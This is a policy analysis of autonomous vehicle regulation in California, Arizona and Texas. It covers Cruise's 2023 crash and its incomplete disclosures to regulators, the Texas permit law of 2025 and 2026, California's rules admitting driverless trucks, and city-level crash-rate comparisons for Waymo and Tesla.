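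## Cruise in San Francisco, where a strict state enforced its rules

According to the California State Assembly, the state's DMV has acted against the permits of only two AV developers, Pony.ai and Cruise. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. It also ran driverless cars in Arizona and Texas, which did not review its technology, so its case gives some idea of what a permit system adds.

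### An expansion and a cut in the same month

In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Cruise carry paying passengers in San Francisco around the clock. The city had wanted the commission to set safety requirements first and then let the service grow in steps, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC* (2023).

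Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. InsideEVs reported that the truck had its siren and red lights on. After the collision, the DMV asked Cruise to cut its fleet by half. Cruise's software wasn't to blame for every stalled robotaxi that year, because activists stopped some by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

Cruise agreed. The DMV needed its consent because the rules allowed only two formal penalties, suspending or revoking a permit, and officials did not want to shut down the whole service. The DMV had asked Cruise to scale back in the same month that another state agency let it expand.

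Cruise hoped to expand its San Francisco fleet again and had arranged to discuss this with the DMV's director on the morning of 3 October.

### The collision at Fifth and Market

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a Cruise car with no passengers. The Nissan's driver fled, and police later judged that driver most at fault. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before it stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath, reached 7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

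The software had mistaken the impact for a collision from the side and told the car to pull out of traffic. The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, as both California and Arizona expected driverless cars to do after a failure. Cruise could have honestly assured either state that its cars could do this, and officials would still not have known what a car might do with a person trapped beneath it.

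### What Cruise told officials

Much of the detail about the next few weeks comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate how Cruise had dealt with its regulators. The firm examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the resulting report with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024).

At 3:45 am on 3 October, Cruise's director of systems integrity alerted colleagues in a chat channel that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met with officials that day. But executives were preoccupied with early news stories that had left out the Nissan and blamed the Cruise car. The employees who briefed officials planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions, without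 bringing up the dragging themselves.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told it first | When it received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video on 3 October that the presenter paused at the impact and never resumed | A few hours later |
| DMV | A video on 3 October; the two sides disagree about where it ended | 13 October, by the DMV's account |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video on 3 October | At that meeting |
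| CPUC | A phone call on 3 October that did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
| News outlets | A clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman | Cruise did not show it to them |

The DMV maintains that the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting recalled playing the full version, though over a poor internet connection. A search of the presenter's computer did not resolve the disagreement. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, but that officials may well have missed the end. Nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging. Two employees told the lawyers they had heard that a colleague was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed it.

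The city officials saw the video that afternoon without technical problems. A fire department official noticed that the car had moved again and asked to see it once more, and Cruise played it as many as six times. This supports Cruise's claim that it had no settled plan to hide the footage. It also shows how much Cruise left to chance, because what each agency learned depended on the video connection and on how closely its officials watched.

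Cruise had no such excuse for omitting the dragging from its written reports. NHTSA requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day report and wrote in its ten-day report that there were no updates. It had assigned a paralegal to draft these reports and let him decide alone whether the second needed changes. Cruise described the dragging in its 30-day report, filed on 3 November after General Motors had urged it to do so.

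Cruise did not file the DMV's own AV crash report, which includes a description of the collision, because the car was operating under a deployment permit. Because of this gap in its reporting rules, California did not require the report for the most serious crash in Cruise's history.

On 10 October, the DMV asked for footage from nine camera views. Three days later, Cruise presented a nine-minute video with six views, omitting the low front cameras that had captured the dragging most clearly. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second version that day. On 16 October, a highway patrol official told the company that it had an "affirmative duty" to disclose such things even if nobody asked.

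Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. That conclusion calls for some caution, because the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes none of General Motors'. The facts in the report that embarrassed the firm's clients are easier to trust.

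### Suspended, not revoked

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) covered the deployment permit, and a companion order dealt with driverless testing. A photo caption in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (Hull and Welch, 2023) said the DMV had revoked a permit, and the California State Assembly used both terms in one briefing paper, but the legal documents are clear that this was a suspension.

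The DMV said it suspended the deployment permit mainly because the cars were not safe for public operation and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It added that it had learned of the car's second movement only from another government agency, which it did not name. Because the DMV relied on both reasons, it is hard to know whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had given a full account on 3 October.

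The suspension had no end date, and Cruise could still test with safety drivers, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). To get the permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested a fix, and account for its failure to share complete data at the start. It never regained permission to operate without a driver, so the suspension had much the same effect as a revocation.

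### What the omission cost

On 27 October, Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations in all its markets, including Arizona and Texas. A few days later it recalled 950 driving systems to change how they responded to a collision. Eleven employees somewhat involved in the briefings eventually left, and the company laid off staff across the business in December.

The fines were small by comparison. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle the claim that it had withheld information, and in June 2024 the commission approved a penalty of $112,500. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million that September for the incomplete crash reports. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened investigations. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation,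 and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

These penalties came to about $2.1 million, which a subsidiary of General Motors could easily afford. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer run its driverless service in its home city. In late 2024, General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business. It kept the technology for Super Cruise, the driver assistance system in its cars. Cruise never recovered from the suspension, but that was probably not the only reason General Motors stopped funding it, since robotaxis were expensive to develop and Waymo was a strong competitor.

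### What Arizona and Texas could have known

There is little sign that officials in Arizona or Texas did anything about Cruise in those weeks. Quinn Emanuel's report has separate parts on federal, California and San Francisco officials but none on regulators in the other two states. This is weak evidence, because the firm was mainly investigating disputes with agencies that had complained. But Cruise described the wider pause as its own decision, and neither state had a permit system like California's that would have let officials order a pause.

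Some of the earliest evidence was in Arizona. Cruise's remote assistance staff worked at a centre there, and one of them later recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". The director who raised the alarm at 3:45 am had relied on data from the same centre. But Arizona's autonomous vehicle rules did not require Cruise to report a San Francisco crash to the state.

Officials in Phoenix or Austin who wanted to check what happened in the crash would have had poor sources. Cruise's first two federal reports omitted the dragging, and reporters had seen a clip that ended before it. Officials could have asked Cruise for the full video, but they would have needed a reason to suspect that something was missing. They would most likely have learned of the dragging when California published its suspension, three weeks after the crash. Arizona and Texas residents therefore benefited from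 an investigation that their own states did not pay for or carry out.

Even if Arizona had known the facts, it might have struggled to act. Its 2021 law normally lets a company certify that it has corrected a safety problem before the state can suspend a vehicle's registration. Cruise had developed a software fix by 2 November, so it could probably have certified this and kept its cars on the road. Arizona had stopped Uber within eight days in 2018, but that was before the law existed, and it was publicly known that Uber's car had killed someone. Cruise's omission was harder to deal with because a state first had to discover it.

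### Whether the permits protected anyone

The favourable reading is that California's permits let officials demand answers and impose a penalty that mattered. Cruise met the DMV the morning after the crash, and the DMV kept asking until it had the full video. Without the permits, the main punishment for hiding the dragging would have been fines that a large company might simply accept. Other developers could also see that they might lose their business in the state if they gave an incomplete account.

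But the permits did not prevent the injury. California had reviewed Cruise's application and accepted the company's certification that its cars were safe, and the CPUC had expanded the service less than two months before the crash. Another driver was at fault for the initial collision, and it would be unreasonable to expect officials to foresee every such case. But they could have asked, when reviewing the application, what the car would do after hitting a pedestrian, and there is no sign that they did.

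The DMV's power over Cruise may also have encouraged the company to keep quiet. Cruise needed the DMV's goodwill to enlarge its fleet, which gave it more reason to worry about how the crash looked. A DMV official later hinted that the department wanted to close the matter before discussing the expansion. The threat of suspension encourages honesty only if companies expect regulators to find out, and the DMV found out with help from another agency.

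The permits did more good than harm. They failed as a check on the software before the crash, but afterwards they got unsafe cars off the road in California and two other states. Cruise might have paused its service anyway once the federal investigation advanced, but it paused only after California had acted.

### Restrictions short of suspension

The DMV rewrote its enforcement powers in April 2026, and they now resemble the bargain it had struck with Cruise in August 2023. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, officials can restrict a testing permit in several ways when an incident doesn't warrant full suspension:

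- reduce the number of cars in a particular area;
- limit where the cars drive, or in what weather;
- shorten their hours;
- require a safety driver or support worker in the car under certain conditions.

The DMV can impose restrictions immediately if testing poses an "imminent hazard". A company can ask it to lift them by submitting data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The rules for deployed fleets also allow such restrictions, so the DMV could now order a fleet cut like the one Cruise accepted voluntarily.

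Pony.ai's 2021 crash injured nobody, and the federal recall that followed covered three vehicles, yet the DMV quickly took away its permit. Cruise had a much larger fleet that carried the public, and after the fire truck collision the DMV negotiated a 50% cut in its size. Suspension becomes harder to use as a service grows, because more people depend on it and the company has more to lose. A partial restriction should be easier to impose early, but it might also tempt officials to keep trimming a fleet they should stop. Halving Cruise's fleet did nothing to correct the fault that caused one of its cars to drag the pedestrian.

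Companies must now also get a modified permit before making any of seven kinds of change, including to their hours of operation. Getting one can require more test miles and safety documents. But the CPUC's separate rules for robotaxis have not changed, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The two agencies could still disagree about how fast a service should grow.

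The DMV has also strengthened its power to investigate. It can suspend or restrict a company that ignores a request for information, and it can demand video and sensor data after a crash. For test cars, however, the rules specifically require companies to store sensor data only for the period before a collision, at least 30 seconds. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian after the collision, so officials investigating a similar case would still need to ask for footage of what happened afterward.

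## Texas adds permits and California admits driverless trucks

The two largest states both changed their AV rules in the spring of 2026. On 28 April California ended its ban on AVs weighing more than 10,000 pounds, which had kept driverless trucks off its roads. On 28 May Texas began to enforce its first permit requirement for driverless services. California loosened its rules on trucks but tightened many others, and Texas tightened its rules too, though by less than the word "permit" suggests. This only partly fits a race to the bottom, in which California, the stricter state, would loosen its rules and Texas would have no reason to tighten its own.

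### What Texas asked for in 2017

SB 2205 took effect in September 2017 and let autonomous vehicles use Texas roads with or without a person inside. According to the House Research Organization's *Specifying requirements for the operation of autonomous vehicles* (2017), the vehicle had to be capable of obeying traffic law, meet federal standards, carry a recording device, be registered, and have ordinary insurance. Companies did not have to tell anyone that they met these conditions. The law also barred cities and state agencies from adding their own rules.

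The bill was much stricter when Senator Kelly Hancock filed it. Companies would have had to certify to NHTSA that their technology could operate safely without a human, and regularly send the agency and the state summaries of their safety records, according to an analysis from the Texas Legislature. *Why Driverless Cars Could Be Travelling Under the Radar in Texas* (Wear, 2018) reported that they would also have had to tell three state agencies when testing would start and roughly where. The final bill included none of these requirements. Hancock said that "stakeholder meetings" with industry and public safety experts had refined the bill, but his staff would not say who attended. General Motors and Waymo testified for the rewritten bill in the House, and nobody testified against it.

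After the Tempe crash in March 2018, Austin's transport officials could not say which companies, if any, were testing in the city. Wear asked five large developers, and none would confirm that it was testing in Texas, although one of the country's most permissive laws had been in effect there for more than six months. Uber, Toyota and Ford named other places where they tested, General Motors did not reply and Waymo declined to comment. Google had come to Austin in 2015, before the law existed.

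More companies came to Texas later. Cruise ran driverless cars there until 2023, and by spring 2026 Waymo covered 140 square miles of Austin, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Truck developers such as Kodiak and Bot Auto also set up in the state. California's ban on large AVs gave truck developers a strong reason to test elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why they picked Texas, because no other state had such a ban.

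### A permit that the industry supported

In 2025 Senator Robert Nichols proposed that companies get state authorisation before running AVs without a driver. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill as filed was meant to make companies submit information for review and to let the state suspend them.

Representative Terry Canales proposed a tougher bill that would have required a public hearing after any fatal AV crash. Tesla's lobbyists publicly opposed it, and it died. Tesla had four lobbyists in Texas that year, but ProPublica (2025) found that state law let them keep most of their contacts with legislators private, so it is hard to say how much they affected the outcome. Canales said the bill failed because it wasn't pro-industry enough.

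Nichols's bill met less resistance from the industry, which had helped to shape it. At a Senate hearing on 2 April 2025, General Motors testified in favour, and Waymo and Kodiak registered their support, according to the Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025). Tesla took no side. The only listed opponent ran a group that campaigns against toll roads. Companies may have wanted a permit like this one because it would place little burden on them and they could show it to a nervous public.

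The bill still died in the House, but with less than a week left in the session, a House member added all of it to SB 2807, a bill about whether safety equipment could make a trucking company's contractors count as employees (ProPublica). The House passed SB 2807 on 28 May, and the governor acted on it on 20 June 2025 (LegiPlex, *Texas Senate Bill SB2807*).

Texas's best-known AV incidents came too late to have prompted the law. Tesla launched its Austin service two days after the governor acted, and the school district's complaints about Waymo began in the following school year. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) linked the new rules to robotaxis that had blocked first responders, which is plausible because the law requires a plan for emergency crews. Nichols's explanation was that more AVs were on the road and it was time to clarify the rules.

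### What a company must certify

The law took effect in September 2025, but the state could not enforce the permit requirement until 28 May 2026, 90 days after the last of its detailed rules. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists what a company must acknowledge in writing about each vehicle:

- it can comply with Texas traffic law;
- it has a recording device;
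- its driving system complies with federal law;
- it can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails;
- it has a Texas registration and title;
- it has the required insurance.

The company must also certify that it has given the state police a plan for how emergency workers should deal with its vehicles.

The Texas permit relies on self-certification by the company. The Texas DMV must approve any complete application, and it doesn't ask for test results, a safety case or a minimum number of test miles. The permit costs nothing and never expires, although the company must report material changes to its paperwork within 30 days. Operating without a permit is a misdemeanour, and each day is a separate offence.

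SB 2807 changed almost nothing about testing, because it applies only to companies carrying passengers or goods commercially with no human driver. A company testing with a safety driver needs no permit, and apparently neither does one testing empty driverless cars. Nichols's original bill would have covered all driverless operation.

Texas officials did worry about deterring companies. The governor's office reviewed the DMV's proposed rules because application requirements "can create barriers to ongoing market participation" (Gunnels, 2025, *Proposed Title 43 Texas Administrative Code Sections 220.23, 220.26, and 220.30*). The office invited public comments for 30 days, received none, and approved the rules.

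### When Texas can take a permit away

The Texas DMV can now suspend, revoke or restrict a permit, which it could not do before because there was no permit. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) of the final law sets out a slow process:

1. The DMV has to find that a vehicle is unsafe and endangers the public, meaning that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, "serious bodily injury".
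2. It sends the company its evidence and a reasonable deadline for fixing the problem.
3. The company can avoid a penalty by fixing the problem and certifying that it has done so, with an explanation.
4. If the company fails to do this, the DMV issues its decision. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, which can take another 10, and the penalty starts only when the decision is final.
5. The company can then demand a hearing before an administrative judge. If the hearing doesn't happen within about 60 days, the company automatically gets its permit back.

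As in Arizona, the DMV can act immediately only over paperwork, if the company fails to keep its documents up to date.

Nichols's bill, as filed, was stricter than the final law on two points. It had no serious-injury test, and it expressly let the DMV act if a company's certification of a fix was inaccurate. The final law omits that express power, though a company that certified a fix it hadn't made would still have failed to correct the problem.

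The DMV also applies the serious-injury test to complaints. Since 28 May anyone has been able to report a dangerous AV, but the department warns that it is unlikely to act on anything below that threshold. In March 2026 a Waymo car in Houston tried to go the wrong way in a carpool lane, and in April another drove into flood water, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Whether either incident would meet the test depends on how officials interpret "likely". Police can still ticket the company, but tickets are a poor way to correct software that repeats the same mistake across a fleet.

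### Waymo and Austin's school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin kept passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal in Texas. In a letter published by NHTSA, the school district counted 19 violations, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo assured the district in writing on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of those five, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

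On 20 November the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The district could not require this, because Texas bars local governments from regulating AVs. Waymo refused. It had updated its software on 17 November and believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

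In December Waymo issued a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, but the violations continued. By late January the district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January, in which the car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison with people. Waymo pointed out in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision by then.

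The federal agencies did the investigating. NHTSA had opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a similar case in Georgia, and the NTSB followed in January. The Texas DMV had no permit to suspend until the end of May. Even if the new process had already been running, it might not have stopped the cars, since Waymo had a software update by mid-November and could have certified that as its fix. The DMV would then have had to show that the fix had failed. California's new rules, by contrast, would let officials restrict a fleet's hours, which is what Austin's schools wanted.

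### Tesla in Texas and California

Seven Democratic legislators asked Tesla to delay its Austin robotaxis until 1 September 2025, when SB 2807 would take effect (Transport Topics' *Democratic Lawmakers Try to Delay Tesla's Robotaxi Rollout* (2025)). The delay would have achieved little, because the state couldn't enforce its permit requirement for almost nine months after that date.

Tesla started its robotaxi service on 22 June with about a dozen Model Y cars and a human monitor in each front passenger seat. Texas did not require the monitors. Within days, NHTSA asked the company about apparent traffic violations, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025).

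In September 2026 Tesla began offering rides in Austin in taxis with no steering wheel. A day later, federal regulators began investigating whether the vehicles met safety rules, according to CultureMap Austin's *Feds launch probe into Tesla's new steering-wheel-free taxis in Austin* (2026). By then Texas law required a company running such a service to state that its driving system complied with federal law. The state accepts that statement without checking it, so any real check has to come from federal officials, who in this case opened their investigation after the rides had begun.

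Tesla could not have launched the same service in California. A company needs a deployment permit there before it can charge the public for driverless rides, and in June 2026 the California State Assembly said Waymo was the only AV company that had one. To get a permit, Tesla would have to meet the new mileage and safety case requirements, and it would also need approval from the Public Utilities Commission. Tesla chose the state with easier requirements for its first robotaxi launch, but it also has its headquarters and a factory in Texas, so the rules may not have been the main reason.

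### California's truck rules

California had been the only state to prohibit large AVs, partly because unions feared for drivers' jobs, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). The new rules let a company test and then deploy driverless trucks, but require 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one, ten times as many as for cars. Trucks must generally avoid streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless they are on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses. They may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized loads or household removals.

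California requires 500,000 test miles in each phase, but only 100,000 of them have to be driven in the state. The other 400,000 can come from states that reviewed nothing. Five trucks that each drove 400 miles a day would need 250 days to drive all 500,000 miles in California, but only 50 days to drive 100,000.

A reasonable argument for the credit is that driving the same truck with the same software yields some information in any state, and making a company repeat 400,000 highway miles would add traffic risk for little new evidence. But miles driven in Texas may not show much about how the truck would handle a mountain pass in California. Texas also doesn't collect mileage figures, so California officials have no state record to check a company's claim against. And the rule gives companies a reason to start in a permissive state, because miles driven there now count towards entry to a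 strict one.

| | Texas, from 28 May 2026 | California, from 28 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a truck with a safety driver | No permit | Permit |
| Commercial driverless trucks | Permit based on the company's written statements | Permit after 500,000 test miles in each phase, with a safety case |
| Review of the technology | None | DMV can question the evidence |
| Immediate action against a dangerous fleet | Only for missing or outdated documents | Restrictions or suspension |

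In August 2026 California issued its first truck permits, to Aurora and Kodiak. The ban had kept both companies from testing their trucks in the state for years (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Both companies must keep a safety driver at the wheel. Kodiak already had a handful of trucks running, mostly around its Mountain View office. Its chief executive called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

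The permits may not last, because on 5 August the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, asked the Alameda Superior Court to repeal the regulations. The union argues that the DMV skipped a required study of their economic impact and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users. It also calls driverless trucks "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), an op-ed defending the rules, concedes that the complaint about the missing study may have merit, but objects that the union wants a repeal instead of the study. If the court threw out the whole April package, California could lose its new safety requirements for robotaxis along with the truck permits. The case was undecided in late August, and no ruling appears to have followed.

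### Whether either state was answering the other

There is little evidence that Texas acted because of California. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2017) states that the first law was meant to set minimum safety requirements, and the law's supporters in the House talked about regulatory certainty. Neither the analysis nor the supporters mentioned a rival state, and Nichols didn't mention one when giving reasons in 2025. The governor's office was concerned about market barriers in general, which probably helped keep the permit requirements light, but Texas still added a permit when it could have kept attracting companies without one.

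The evidence for California is a little stronger. The California DMV announced that it was "opening the California market" to driverless freight, and its director said the changes would support the industry's growth. Officials also knew that developers had been gaining experience elsewhere, since they chose to credit out-of-state miles. The ban must have been harder to defend because no other state had one. Still, no California official seems to have named Texas as the reason, and the DMV raised its requirements for cars in the same package. It also asked truck companies for a million test miles, which a state trying to undercut Texas would be unlikely to do.

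Texas and California have moved closer on allowing driverless trucks and requiring permits for driverless services, but not on how much proof a company must provide. California's decisions can affect Texas even when Texas law doesn't change. In November 2026, Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets after two traffic incidents led California regulators to step in (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*).

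## Crash records in strict and permissive states

If light rules made AVs more dangerous, Arizona and Texas should have more crashes per mile than California on similar roads. Nobody could check this properly before 2021, because California required crash reports and the other two states didn't. Companies now have to send the federal government the same reports from every state, and Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city. Waymo's cars do not seem to have injured people more often in the permissive states, but one company's robotaxi service is a poor guide to how safely developers test.

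### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. It binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 by May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). A company must report a crash on a public road if its automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, even if a safety driver took over at the last moment. The order also covers Level 2 driver assistance, but only for more serious crashes.

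NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the order's terms. The table compares the new terms with the earlier ones. The law firm Sidley described the earlier terms in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, and the trade publication FleetOwner covered them when the order was new.

| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious AV crashes | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days |
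| Other AV crashes | Monthly, for any injury or property damage | Monthly, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the AV hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

The five-day deadline applies if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, if an airbag deploys, or if a vehicle needs towing. A company no longer has to report when another car lightly bumps its stationary car. Counts from before and after June 2025 are therefore not quite comparable.

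A company that fails to report fully or truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The companies still write the reports themselves, and Cruise's first two reports on one crash omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA looks for omissions by checking police reports, news stories and complaints from the public.

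Under the order, Arizona can no longer look safe merely by collecting fewer reports than California. Comparing states is still difficult, however, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

### Why the state totals mislead

The California State Assembly's briefing paper of June 2026 lists 1,352 AV crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, but gives no dates for them. The total of 2,024 is more than twice the 927 crashes that companies reported in the latest 12 months, so the figures must cover several years and presumably go back to 2021. Over that whole period, companies reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. The Tempe death came too early to be included.

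California has had three times as many crashes as Arizona, but AVs have also driven much further there. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 149.5 million driverless miles in California, compared with 92.1 million in Phoenix and 21.1 million in Austin, according to its safety data hub. The fleet is growing so quickly that crashes would increase even if the cars were getting safer. Waymo's driverless total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, by its earlier count, to 271.3 million six months later.

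The state crash totals include other companies and test cars with safety drivers, so dividing them by Waymo's miles would give the wrong crash rate. California collects test mileage, but Arizona and Texas don't, so outsiders cannot work out a crash rate for all AVs in Arizona or Texas.

The totals also count a scraped bumper the same as a wrecked car. For *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' accounts of 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. They dropped those that happened off public roads, involved a car under manual control or weren't crashes. For the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side.

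Only an estimated 22% of the reported crashes would have led to a call to the police. The share was 33% in Phoenix (45 of 136) and 19% in San Francisco (82 of 442). San Francisco had more than three times as many reported crashes as Phoenix, but less than twice as many that were estimated to warrant a call.

### Waymo's figures by city

Waymo's hub offers a better comparison because the crashes and the miles come from the same driverless fleet over the same period. It compares the crashes in the federal reports with an estimate for human drivers in the same area, using a method from a series of journal papers by Waymo's researchers. The latest paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the hub's present total.

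The estimate for human drivers starts from police records and state mileage data, excluding freeways. Waymo raises the injury figure because NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table shows crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, any injury | Human estimate, any injury | Difference | Waymo, any airbag deployed |
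|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 0.30 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 0.32 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 0.28 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 0.24 |

Waymo's cars had about 0.76 injury crashes per million miles in California (San Francisco and Los Angeles combined), a higher rate than in either Phoenix or Austin, which are in the permissive states of Arizona and Texas. The difference is modest, and between California and Phoenix it is slightly too small to rule out chance by the usual statistical test. California's rate is based on about 113 crashes and Phoenix's on about 52.

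The airbag figures are even closer together. They may also be more reliable, since an airbag either deploys or doesn't, while an injury report may rest on a complaint of pain.

Waymo has a stake in these results, and it chose the estimate of the human crash rate. That estimate includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person or a professional taxi driver. The estimate also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The 32% correction for unreported crashes is a national figure, and the true share may vary from city to city.

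In Waymo's favour, it publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. It would also have trouble hiding a serious crash, given the federal penalties. Its estimated safety advantage over human drivers is so large that modest errors would not erase it.

### An independent check with a different ranking

Teoh and colleagues calculated their own crash rates for 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes of Waymo's driverless cars that they thought a person might have reported to the police. They compared these with the rates of police-reported crashes among human drivers, again leaving out freeways. The rates in the table are per million miles.

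| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | Waymo injury rate | Human injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | 0 | 1.42 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The researchers don't work for Waymo, but they relied on the company's mileage figures and the crash reports it filed with NHTSA.

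Austin is the only city where Waymo did worse, but that result depends on two crashes in just over half a million miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. The hub's later figures for Austin, which cover nearly 40 times the distance, are more informative.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers looks largest in San Francisco on the company's hub, but in the IIHS study it looks smallest there, Austin aside. Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the human crash rate. Waymo puts human drivers' injury-crash rate in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported injuries explains only a small part of that gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole built-up area, while Waymo gave extra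 weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most.

Waymo's approach is fairer for judging how its cars compare with people on the same streets, but the disagreement makes it much harder to compare states. One way to allow for San Francisco's difficult streets is to divide Waymo's crash rate in each city by the human rate there. Waymo's San Francisco cars then look better than its Phoenix cars if the human rates come from Waymo's estimate, but worse if they come from the institute's.

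State reporting rules also affect the crash records of human drivers. The damage threshold for reporting a crash was $300 in Arizona, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. Arizona's police records therefore include more minor crashes, which makes Waymo look better in Phoenix. Injury rates avoid most of this problem, and Waymo's were lower than human drivers' by a similar amount in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, between 76% and 81%.

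### What is known about Tesla and Cruise

No comparable figures exist for other companies, because they publish little or no mileage data. Tesla's record matters most, because the company launched its robotaxis in Texas without any state review and still cannot sell driverless rides in California.

Tesla reported 14 robotaxi crashes in its first eight months or so in Austin, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) compared these with an estimated 800,000 miles driven, or one crash every 57,000 miles. It concluded that the cars crashed about four times as often as human drivers by Tesla's own measure of minor collisions, and eight times as often by an NHTSA figure of one crash every 500,000 miles.

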